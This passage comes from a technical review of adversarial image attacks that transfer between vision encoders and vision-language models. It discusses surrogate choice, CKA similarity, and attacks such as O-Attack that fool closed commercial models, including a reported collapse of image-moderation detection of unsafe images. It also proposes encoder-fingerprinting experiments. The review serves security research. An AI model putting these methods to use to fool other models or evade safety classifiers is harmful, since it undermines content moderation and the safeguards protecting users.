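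Hwang and colleagues then estimated how much each of 13 architectural features contributed to the similarity scores. The broad type of network, such as convolutional or transformer, mattered most. The first layer, which splits or filters the input image, mattered about as much as basic components deeper in the network.

The first layer could even matter more than whether a network was convolutional or a transformer. When the researchers sorted the networks into ten groups by transfer, ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with transformers that also begin by cutting the image into squares 4 pixels wide. Transformers with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches were in different groups. CLIP encoders come with several patch sizes, so two encoders with the same training data may still differ in a way that affects transfer. However, part of the measured effect of input size may come from resizing,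 because the researchers resized attack images whenever two networks took images of different sizes.

The score measures transfer itself, so it can't be used to test whether similarity predicts transfer. As a separate check, Hwang and colleagues averaged the predictions of every pair of networks and measured how much the errors fell. Errors fell more for less similar pairs, with a correlation of −0.32 between similarity and error reduction across 2,346 pairs. They call this correlation strong, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. The score also averages both directions of transfer, which would hide cases where attacks transfer mainly one way, such as between CLIP and its robust descendants.

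### ALBEF and TCL

The most discussed pair of similar image-text models is ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), and TCL, introduced in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2022). Both can find the caption that belongs to a picture. They encode the picture and the caption separately, then combine the two encodings in another network called the fusion encoder.

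The two models have the same ViT-B/16 vision encoder design, and their text encoders and fusion encoders also match in size. Both were trained for 30 epochs on the same four image-caption datasets, which total about 4 million images. TCL adds training tasks that compare two altered views of an image and match the whole image with its parts.

TCL doesn't appear to descend from ALBEF. In both models, the text encoder starts from the first six layers of BERT, a public language model, and the fusion encoder starts from the last six. ALBEF's vision encoder starts from weights trained on ImageNet, but the main text of the TCL paper gives no starting weights for its vision encoder. If TCL used the same ImageNet weights, the two vision encoders belong to one family through a common ancestor. Even if it didn't, the models are related through BERT, so they are not a clear example of two models with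 no shared weights.

Two papers give opposite impressions of how well attacks transfer between models that share an architecture. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, emphasize how far the success rate falls. Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*, call it remarkably high. Their tests were very similar except for the perturbation budgets, 2/255 and 8/255. Both papers report identical success rates for an attack that changes only the caption, which suggests that they used the same models and images.

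The next table gives results for a standard attack on the image alone. The attack succeeds when the model no longer ranks a correct caption first. Both CLIP models are OpenAI's, one with a ViT-B/16 encoder and one with a convolutional encoder (CNN).

| Made on | Tested on | Shared | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | TCL | Data, encoder design, BERT | 3.1% | 24.0% |
| TCL | ALBEF | Data, encoder design, BERT | 6.2% | 35.8% |
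| CLIP ViT | CLIP CNN | Data, objective | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| CLIP CNN | CLIP ViT | Data, objective | 1.1% | 5.4% |
| ALBEF | CLIP ViT | Encoder design | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| CLIP ViT | ALBEF | Encoder design | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| ALBEF | CLIP CNN | Neither data nor design | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| CLIP CNN | ALBEF | Neither data nor design | 2.1% | 2.3% |

At the smaller budget, images made on ALBEF fooled CLIP ViT more often than they fooled TCL. This seems to contradict any link between similarity and transfer, but the CLIP ViT rate probably has another cause, because quadrupling the budget raised it by less than 2 points, compared with 21 points for TCL. ALBEF takes larger pictures than CLIP, and Lu and colleagues shrank its images before giving them to CLIP. The shrinking alone could change some rankings. Running unaltered pictures through the same resizing would check this.

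The change in transfer rate between budgets is more informative than either rate alone. It was largest between ALBEF and TCL, smaller between the two CLIP models, and close to zero between CLIP ViT and ALBEF, which have the same encoder design. Gao and colleagues attribute the high transfer between ALBEF and TCL to their shared architecture. Encoder design can't be the whole reason, because images made on CLIP ViT had a success rate of only 3.1% on ALBEF.

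The papers' stronger attack, SGA, alters both the caption and the picture, using several resized copies of the picture. Examples made on ALBEF succeeded against TCL 45.4% of the time with a budget of 2/255 and 87.9% with 8/255, compared with 97.2% and 99.9% against ALBEF itself. So the difference in budget explains most of the disagreement between the two papers. The method also matters, because without the resized copies Gao and colleagues got 70.1% on TCL at the larger budget, although the two models were just as similar.

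SGA changes captions as well as images, so its success rates on other models don't measure image transfer alone. Its success rate from ALBEF to CLIP ViT was 36.7%, but changing only the caption achieved 29.3%. On TCL, changing only the caption achieved just 12.6%, so the altered image must account for most of SGA's 87.9%.

Two comparisons in Gao and colleagues' SGA results come close to separating data from architecture. CLIP ViT and ALBEF share an encoder design that differs from CLIP CNN's, but only CLIP ViT shares CLIP CNN's training data and objective. Adversarial images and captions made on CLIP ViT fooled CLIP CNN 53.3% of the time, against 39.6% for those made on ALBEF. With caption changes alone, the rates were 30.4% for CLIP ViT and 32.7% for ALBEF, so the gap probably comes from the images.

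The other comparison keeps the surrogates' data and objective the same. With ALBEF as the target, CLIP ViT reached 22.4% and CLIP CNN 15.6%, so sharing the target's encoder design added about 7 points. The gap was also 7 points with TCL as the target. Both kinds of similarity therefore seem to help transfer. Some surrogates produce more transferable images than others regardless of the target, so we can't safely conclude that data and objective matter twice as much as design.

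### What CKA measures

Instead of asking why two models might be alike, a researcher can measure how similarly they represent the same pictures. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Give both models the same $n$ images and write their embeddings as tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per image. Subtract each column's average, so that every column sums to zero. Linear CKA, the simplest version, is then

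$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top of the fraction grows when numbers in one model's embeddings rise and fall with numbers in the other's. The bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

Here is an invented example with four images and three tiny models:

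| Image | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright photo of a dog | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Dark photo of a cat | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Bright photo of a car | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Dark photo of a truck | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

Model A separates animals from vehicles, B separates bright photos from dark ones, and C does both. For A and B, the products of the two columns are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero, so their CKA is 0. For A and C, the formula gives

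$$\frac{4^2 + 0^2}{4 \times \sqrt{4^2+4^2}} = \frac{16}{22.6} \approx 0.71$$

Rotating C's coordinates wouldn't change this score, which suits attacks on pictures, since these transfer perfectly between rotated copies of a network.

CKA has a more serious limitation as a predictor of transfer. It compares how models represent ordinary images, while transfer depends on how the models respond to small alterations. Suppose two patches of a picture always have the same brightness in ordinary photographs. One model computes its embedding from the brightness of the left patch, and another does the same calculation with the right patch. Their embeddings of every ordinary photograph match, so their CKA is 1, but an attack that alters only the left patch has no effect on the second model.

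Transfer can also be perfect when CKA is low. Suppose a model represents 25 unrelated distinctions equally strongly, and one of them is A's distinction between animals and vehicles. The model's CKA with A is $1/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.2. If the model computes that distinction from the pixels exactly as A does, any alteration that makes A classify an animal as a vehicle changes the model's measure of that distinction in the same way.

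### CKA's record as a predictor

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) compared CKA with transfer among 20 convolutional classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, using 14 attack variants. Some of the attacks follow gradients, some search for the smallest change that makes the source network misclassify an image, and some use only the network's outputs.

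The researchers found no consistent correlation between CKA similarity and transfer rates. For each source network and attack, they correlated the source's CKA similarity to each of the other 19 networks with the transfer rates to those networks, using four kinds of correlation. AlexNet, the VGG models and the DenseNet models showed signs of a relationship, but the ResNet and RegNet models showed none. The correlations above 0.8 showed no clear pattern either. For AlexNet, some of the highest correlations came from transfer rates that differed by only 7 points between targets.

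The paper uses the absolute values of the correlations, which hides their direction. This could matter a lot for small networks such as AlexNet. CKA similarity tended to fall as the difference in the number of layers grew, and large networks were the easiest targets. The networks least similar to AlexNet may therefore have been the easiest to fool with adversarial images made using AlexNet, which would produce a strong correlation opposite to the expected direction. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

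The test was also limited because the networks' CKA scores varied little, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Klause and Bunzel tried a version that compares only layers at similar depths. This widened the range to 0.40–0.75, but it predicted transfer no better.

Some of the transfer rates are also odd. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change transferred 92% to 93% of the time, although such changes are usually fragile. The average success rate on the attacked network itself was 87%. Projected gradient descent, a common gradient attack, transferred 46% of the time in its untargeted form, yet the text gives its range across the networks as 75% to 92%. Errors unrelated to the attacks may have inflated some of the rates, so a null result from these data is weak evidence against CKA.

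Klause and Bunzel's most positive result comes from a decision tree, a model that predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no splits. They gave it the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For black-box attacks and Carlini and Wagner's attacks, the tree's squared error was 94% to 99% lower than that from always predicting the average. For two standard gradient attacks combined, its error was 6% to 19% higher than that baseline.

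The successful predictions may have little to do with similarity. Most of the 20 networks probably have a distinctive number of layers, so the tree could use layer count to identify a target and base its prediction on how easily other attacks had fooled that network. The researchers tested on a random fifth of the data, so the same networks appeared in both the training and test sets. Removing the CKA similarity score from the inputs, or testing on networks left out of training, would show whether CKA contributes anything.

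Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless treat this work as evidence that CKA can estimate the success of black-box attacks. They recommend that developers test a new model with attacks from several surrogates, some with high CKA to the model and some with low. They report no new attack results, so the paper doesn't count as a second test of CKA.

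Using dissimilar surrogates is a sensible way to look for different weaknesses, but the thresholds Cox and Bunzel propose would be hard to meet. They suggest a CKA of about 0.55 or more for similar surrogates and 0.35 or less for dissimilar ones. These values are two standard deviations from the average among the 20 networks. If the scores followed a bell curve, only four or five of the 190 pairs would pass each threshold, and many networks would have no suitable partner.

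An attacker or tester choosing one surrogate has no good reason, based on these studies, to pick the one with the highest CKA. The source network's own properties look more useful. AlexNet was the best source for 8 of the 14 attacks, and RegNet_X_32GF, a much larger network, was the easiest target for all 14. Mei and colleagues also found that a robust version of CLIP was a much better surrogate than plain CLIP for several unrelated VLMs.

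A better measure of representations might still predict transfer. Yang and colleagues, in their comparison of vision encoders, also tested several scores that compare an encoder's representations with a language model's. These scores predicted benchmark results less well as the set of encoders became more varied. Rescaling the representations so that a few strong directions no longer dominated raised one score's average rank correlation from 0.19 to 0.78. Yang and colleagues did not test attacks, but strong directions also dominate linear CKA, and the same correction would be easy to try there.

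### Separating data from architecture

Correlations can't identify the cause of transfer when several kinds of similarity occur together. ALBEF and TCL differ from the two CLIP models in training data, objective, image size, text encoder and the use of a fusion encoder. Each of these differences splits the four models into the same two groups, so each correlates equally well with transfer across the 12 combinations of surrogate and target.

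Larger studies have a related problem. The 2,346 pairs in Hwang and colleagues' study come from 69 networks, and one unusually fragile network affects 68 pairs. A fair test of similarity has to allow for good surrogates and easy targets. If $p_{st}$ is the success rate from surrogate $s$ to target $t$, one simple way is to fit

$$\log\frac{p_{st}}{1-p_{st}} = a_s + b_t + c\,k_{st}$$

where $a_s$ is the general strength of the surrogate, $b_t$ is the general weakness of the target, and $k_{st}$ is their similarity. Similarity helps to predict transfer only if $c$ is clearly above zero. Even then, $c$ mixes the effects of data, objective and architecture unless the researchers vary them separately.

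None of the studies above separates the effects of training data and architecture for encoders trained on captions. An experiment could do this by training eight encoders with the same objective, using two architectures, two datasets with no images in common, and two random initializations for each combination. Attacks between the two encoders with the same architecture and data would show how much transfers without shared weights. Changing only the dataset, then only the architecture, would show how much each contributes. The experiment could then put each frozen encoder into an otherwise identical VLM to test whether the same effects appear in the VLMs' answers.

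Public encoders offer a cheaper way to test the effect of training data. By most accounts, researchers can download CLIP encoders of the same ViT design, each trained on a different dataset: OpenAI's private data, LAION, DataComp, MetaCLIP's data or DFN, a filtered dataset. The encoders aren't perfectly matched, since some use a different activation function (the simple formula applied to numbers between layers) and they processed different numbers of pictures during training. Most of the public datasets also come from the same crawl of the web, and DFN's pictures were selected from the pool collected for DataComp. Strong transfer between the DFN and DataComp encoders could therefore be due to shared training pictures.

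Splitting one dataset at random into two halves would help with this last difficulty, because the halves would contain different pictures of the same kinds. If attacks transferred as well between encoders trained on different halves as between encoders trained on the same half, learning from the same individual pictures would matter little. Measuring transfer between an encoder trained on either half and one trained on another kind of picture, such as drawings or medical scans, would then test whether the kind of picture matters.

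## Attack images that cross encoder families and reach closed systems

Most attacks described so far used one public encoder, and many lost much of their effect on models with a different kind of encoder. Newer attacks use several encoders at once and succeed on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They are the best evidence against the claim that embedding attacks rarely transfer across encoder families. Results from open models tested with the same images are more useful for studying lineage than the commercial results, because the open models' encoders are known.

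### Three CLIP encoders against GPT and Gemini

When Zhang and colleagues used only CLIP-L/14 to create their Grounding-Driven Attack, it did poorly on closed models. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, it spoiled 16.6% of GPT-4o's captions and 12.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, compared with 33% to 41% for the open models with other kinds of encoder. Doubling the limit to 16/255 raised the closed-model rates only to about 20%.

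They then changed the attack in two ways at once, computing it on three CLIP encoders (L/14, B/16 and B/32) and randomly transforming the picture during optimization to make the attack depend less on exact pixel positions. They don't mention changing the budget, so it was presumably still 8/255. The table shows how often each attack spoiled a caption with both changes.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
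|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding-Driven Attack | 80.0% | 66.8% | 81.7% |
| VT-Attack | 64.3% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| Cui and colleagues | 52.0% | 45.6% | 59.0% |
| Attack-Bard | 45.7% | 36.9% | 53.3% |

As in the open-model tests, any caption that a second VLM judges wrong counts as a success. The paper doesn't report how often the judge rejects captions of unaltered photographs, but the rate should be lower than the single-encoder attack's success rate after JPEG compression, which was 8.4% on GPT-4o and 8.8% on Gemini. False rejections therefore can't explain success rates of 67% or 80%.

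The rate on GPT-4o rose from 16.6% to 80.0% without a SigLIP, InternViT or DINOv2 encoder among the surrogates. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the extra encoders and the random transformations separately, so we can't tell which change contributed more to the increase. They also didn't run the stronger version on open models, so we can't compare its results on open and closed models.

The single-encoder attack did more damage when the models classified CIFAR-10 pictures. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 2.2% to 32.0% and Gemini's from 8.0% to 31.8%, so the attack overturned about 30% and 26% of their correct labels. GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61 of 100 altered chest X-rays, but this result is hard to interpret because the paper gives no error rate for the clean X-rays, and a model guessing at random among the four possible diagnoses would be wrong 75% of the time.

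### A chosen scene in 24 models

*One Attack to Fool Them All*, from September 2026, uses a harder test. Its method, O-Attack, alters a photograph so that a model describes it as a different, chosen picture. The surrogates are CLIP-B/16, CLIP-B/32 and a larger CLIP (g/14) trained on LAION, and the standard perturbation budget is 16/255. The tested model describes both the altered photograph and the chosen picture, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions. A score above 0.5 counts as success.

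O-Attack averaged a 77.1% success rate on ten models the paper calls frontier commercial models, and 81.7% on 14 others. An older attack called COA averaged 0.6% and 0.5% on the same two groups, so accidental matches must be rare.

Several of the ten "commercial" models have public weights. The table lists some models with known encoders above four closed ones, and its encoder column relies partly on generally accepted accounts. M-Attack is an older method that uses the same three surrogates and budget.

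| Target | Encoder | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.9% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | SigLIP | 62.9% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | InternViT | 61.0% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | From SigLIP 2 | 57.8% | 88.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Probably from SigLIP | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 3 | From SigLIP | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.3 | Undisclosed | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Claude 4.6 | Undisclosed | 42.8% | 81.6% |
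| Gemini 3.1 | Undisclosed | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 29.1% | 77.2% |

None of the six known encoders is believed to derive from a surrogate's weights. Even LLaVA-1.6's CLIP was trained separately and has a different size. All six results are therefore transfers across encoder families in the strict sense, and O-Attack's lowest rate among them is 71.4%. This rate is very hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer across families is rare.

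Training similarity may still help transfer. LLaVA-1.6, whose encoder was trained on the same images as two of the surrogates, has the highest rate in both columns. But DeepSeek-VL2 nearly matches it under O-Attack, and the models with SigLIP or SigLIP 2 ancestry differ from one another by up to 24 points. The attack method mattered more, as switching from M-Attack to O-Attack raised Gemma 3's rate by 45 points with the same surrogates, target and budget.

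At a smaller budget of 8/255, the older method, M-Attack, transferred a chosen caption to Kimi K2.5 for only 2% of images and to Claude 4.6 for 4%. O-Attack succeeded on 25% and 40%, respectively.

The paper's references for "Claude 4.6" and "Gemini 3.1" point to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so these closed models may not have been the companies' largest. In a separate test of image moderation, GPT-5.5 recognized 76.3% of unsafe images without an attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 recognized 65.7%. O-Attack lowered these rates to 9.1% and 1.0%.

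### One pattern for every picture

Most attacks compute a new alteration for each image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) instead computed a single pattern, within a budget of 12/255, and added it to every image in 12 datasets. They tested no closed models, but they drew on pools of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP-type encoders as surrogates, far more than the other studies used.

The targets were nine other encoders and four VLMs. Five of the encoders were OpenAI's CLIP models, and the rest were a SigLIP, an EVA-CLIP, a MetaCLIP and a CLIPA (a CLIP variant that trains on shorter inputs). The researchers measured success as the relative drop from the model's score on clean images. The encoder column below averages this drop over eight classification datasets, and the other columns show the drop in caption scores on MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

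| Surrogates in the pool | Nine encoders | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | 34.1% | 9.4% | 12.3% | 18.9% |
| 16 | 69.2% | 39.6% | 21.0% | 23.2% | 44.8% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 24.2% | 24.6% | 52.9% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 53.3% | 29.6% | 28.6% | 64.1% |

None of the pools contains an OpenAI encoder, so the results for OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 are transfers between families. Huang and colleagues plot the results for individual encoders without printing the numbers, though they report that their pattern beat all the older ones on each of the nine. The average is high enough on one dataset to give a minimum for every encoder. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 categories, the pattern from the 16-encoder pool caused an average drop of 97.5%. No drop can exceed 100%, so even the least affected encoder must have lost about

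$$9 \times 97.5\% - 8 \times 100\% = 77.5\%$$

of its accuracy. This includes the SigLIP encoder, although the pool contained no SigLIP and nothing trained on SigLIP's data. Tiny pictures are easy to spoil, however. On the larger photographs of ImageNet the average drop was 56.0%, which is too low to give a useful minimum.

Results from older patterns make lineage look even less important. One pattern, made using three ordinary ImageNet classifiers that share none of CLIP's weights, data or training objective, lowered the nine encoders' accuracy by 50.8%, slightly more than the pattern from a single CLIP-type surrogate. The researchers took some of the older patterns ready-made from their developers, so the budgets may not match exactly.

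A VLM's encoder also predicted little about transfer. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5 both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 both use an EVA-CLIP encoder. With the largest pool, the models within each pair differ by 24 and 36 points, but the two pairs' averages differ by only 5. Part of the variation may come from image size, because the researchers made the pattern at 224 pixels and stretched it to 448 for MiniGPT-4 and 364 for BLIP-2.

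They call all these tests strictly black-box because no target encoder appears in the pools. But by most accounts, the 64-encoder pool includes an EVA-CLIP that started from the same pretrained network as the encoder in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. When the pool grew from 32 to 64, BLIP-2's drop increased by 11 points, more than any other model's. MiniGPT-4's increased by only 4, so including a related encoder in the pool didn't consistently help the attack.

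The researchers also made patterns that target a chosen text. With the largest pool, the nine encoders matched the attacked image to that text 80.4% of the time on average, even though the text competed with all the ordinary labels. The caption scores don't support the researchers' claim that the VLMs' answers closely match the target text. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 14.2 on BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU-4 penalizes paraphrases heavily, so some answers may have expressed the right meaning in other words.

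### More encoders or more kinds of encoder?

An attacker may need surrogates from many families for an attack to cross families, or a few CLIP encoders may be enough, in which case variety matters less. No study has tested this directly by keeping the number of surrogates fixed and changing only how varied they are.

In the X-Transfer results, increasing the number of surrogates from one to 16 added 21 points on the nine encoders. The next 16 added 4, and the last 32 added 2. The larger pools also have more architectures, more training datasets and bigger networks, so the gains can't be attributed to the number of surrogates alone. Pool size also slightly overstates how many distinct encoders are used. The 32-encoder pool contains three pairs of checkpoints saved one epoch apart in the same training run, and the second checkpoint in each pair can't add much.

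At each step, X-Transfer computes gradients on only a few encoders from its pool, favoring those that the current pattern fools least. With the 16-encoder pool, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16. Choosing encoders at random gave 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the guided choice. Most of the benefit therefore comes from using many encoders over the whole run.

Huang and colleagues argue that variety in training data is important, because the encoders that the attack chose most often were trained on different datasets. This is weak evidence, since the attack keeps choosing whichever encoders still resist it, and large vision transformers may resist longest regardless of their training data.

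O-Attack needed few surrogates. On six of the commercial models, it averaged between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two CLIP encoders and 81.4% with three. Adding a fourth, a CLIP-B/32 trained on LAION instead of OpenAI's data, raised the average only to 82.2%.

Two other attacks in the same paper allow a rough comparison between similar and mixed surrogates. M-Attack-V2 uses four CLIP encoders, while MPCAttack uses three CLIPs, DINOv2 and the small VLM InternVL3-1B (though the paper elsewhere counts six surrogates for it). On the ten commercial models, M-Attack-V2 averaged 65.5% and MPCAttack 64.6%. On the 14 others, M-Attack-V2 averaged 69.6% and MPCAttack 71.5%. MPCAttack scored 85.1% on InternVL3.5, only one point more than M-Attack-V2, even though InternVL3.5 most likely has an encoder related to InternVL3-1B's.

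AnyAttack, which combines a CLIP, an EVA-02 and a plain vision transformer, averaged only 2.1% on the commercial models. These methods differ in many ways besides their surrogates, so the comparisons aren't controlled. But they provide no evidence that adding other families to a set of CLIP encoders is the main reason attacks transfer to commercial models.

Varying the image during optimization seems to matter about as much as adding encoders. With three surrogates, O-Attack's average rose from 71.7% to 81.4% when it used ten random crops of the image at each step instead of three. Random transformations alone may also account for some of the large improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on GPT-4o.

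A simple experiment could better test whether mixing encoder families improves transfer. Researchers could run the same attack with four CLIP encoders, then with one encoder each from CLIP, SigLIP, InternViT and DINOv2, and test both sets of images on VLMs whose encoders are unrelated to any of these.

### Features that unrelated encoders respond to

The strongest attacks produce alterations with recognizable content. *One Attack to Fool Them All* amplifies O-Attack's alterations and finds contours and object shapes from the chosen picture, whereas several older attacks leave more fragmented texture. If a photograph contains a faint market scene, a network that recognizes markets and is sensitive enough to pick up the faint version can detect it, even if the network shares no ancestor with CLIP.

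X-Transfer's patterns often look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless writing. This surprised Huang and colleagues, because the attack only pushed embeddings away from the originals, without a target image. The shapes became clearer to people as the encoder pool grew and the attack got stronger. However, CLIP encoders don't associate the patterns with buildings, and they match some to unrelated things such as cheese. So the features that these encoders share aren't necessarily the ones people see.

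The patterns also depend on what the surrogates learned. CLIP encoders trained on aerial and satellite pictures produced patterns that resemble such pictures. But changing the photographs used to compute the attack made little difference, with an average drop of 69.2% for ImageNet and 65.4% for MSCOCO. Both results suggest that common features in the encoders' training data help attacks transfer between networks that share no weights.

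O-Attack's design is based on a similar idea. Its developers used CKA to compare the last five layers of two CLIP surrogates with those of LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. Some pairs of earlier layers were more alike than the final layers, so they made the attack match the chosen picture at several late layers of the surrogate. In one ablation, adding these layers raised the average success rate from 60.7% to 71.2%. This supports the design, but it doesn't show that CKA predicts transfer, because the developers didn't compare target models with high and low CKA scores. Both target models may also have encoders that descend from CLIP, so the measurements don't show that CLIP and SigLIP are similar.

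According to *One Attack to Fool Them All*, VCP-Attack, presented at CVPR 2026, pulls the image towards its target only within "semantic subspaces", small sets of embedding directions that it builds during the attack. If different encoders respond to the same directions, this restriction should remove changes that affect only the surrogate. The paper doesn't test VCP-Attack, so VCP-Attack's success rates can't be compared with O-Attack's. Success on other models would be only indirect evidence that encoders share these directions. A direct test would select the directions on one encoder and measure whether changing an image along them moves the embeddings of separately trained encoders more than equally large changes along other directions.

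### What success on a closed model implies about its encoder

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't named the encoders in their current flagship models, so success rates don't show whether an attack worked because the model's encoder descends from CLIP or SigLIP or because an unrelated encoder responds to the same features.

Suppose a closed model contains either OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 or an encoder with SigLIP or SigLIP 2 ancestry, and both seem equally likely at first. O-Attack succeeded 95.5% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 and 83.6% on average on the four models in the table with SigLIP or SigLIP 2 ancestry. After one successful image, the probability of CLIP is

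$$\frac{0.955}{0.955 + 0.836} \approx 0.53$$

A single successful attack barely changes the odds that a model has CLIP or SigLIP ancestry. The success rate over many images could be more informative, but it ranges from 71% to 95% for models with SigLIP or SigLIP 2 ancestry, and all four closed models in the table fall within that range. A model with an unrelated encoder might too, and Kimi K3 would be a good test because its encoder reportedly started from random weights. If O-Attack also succeeded about 80% of the time on Kimi K3, a similar rate on GPT-5.4 would not be evidence of CLIP or SigLIP ancestry.

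Failures are just as ambiguous. A closed system may resize, crop or compress images in ways that damage the attack before it reaches the encoder. The attack may also be weak, as it was when the success rate on GPT-4o was only 16.6%. Later attacks developed against CLIP encoders alone reached 80.0%, so the earlier rate was little evidence that GPT-4o's encoder was very different from CLIP.

The most direct evidence would come from the developer stating which weights the encoder started from, or from an independent evaluator allowed to inspect them. Without either, researchers could build two sets of images, one meant to fool models that contain CLIP but not models that contain SigLIP, and another meant to do the reverse. They could adapt Lukas and colleagues' method for fingerprinting classifiers. If the CLIP set fooled a closed model and the SigLIP set did not, a CLIP ancestor would become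 much more likely.

Brittle attacks would be better for this purpose than O-Attack, since an image that fools nearly every model can't show which encoder family a model uses. A good starting point would be the images Mei and colleagues made on plain CLIP, which ruined the captions of a LLaVA with that encoder but barely affected Qwen-VL. The researchers would first have to measure how often each set of images identifies the right family on open VLMs. They would need to test models with different backbones, image sizes and amounts of encoder training, including some whose encoders belong to neither family.

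Even then, only a positive result would be very informative. The same CLIP images hardly affected mPLUG-Owl2 or the robust descendants of CLIP, so a closed model that resisted them could still have started from CLIP and changed during training.
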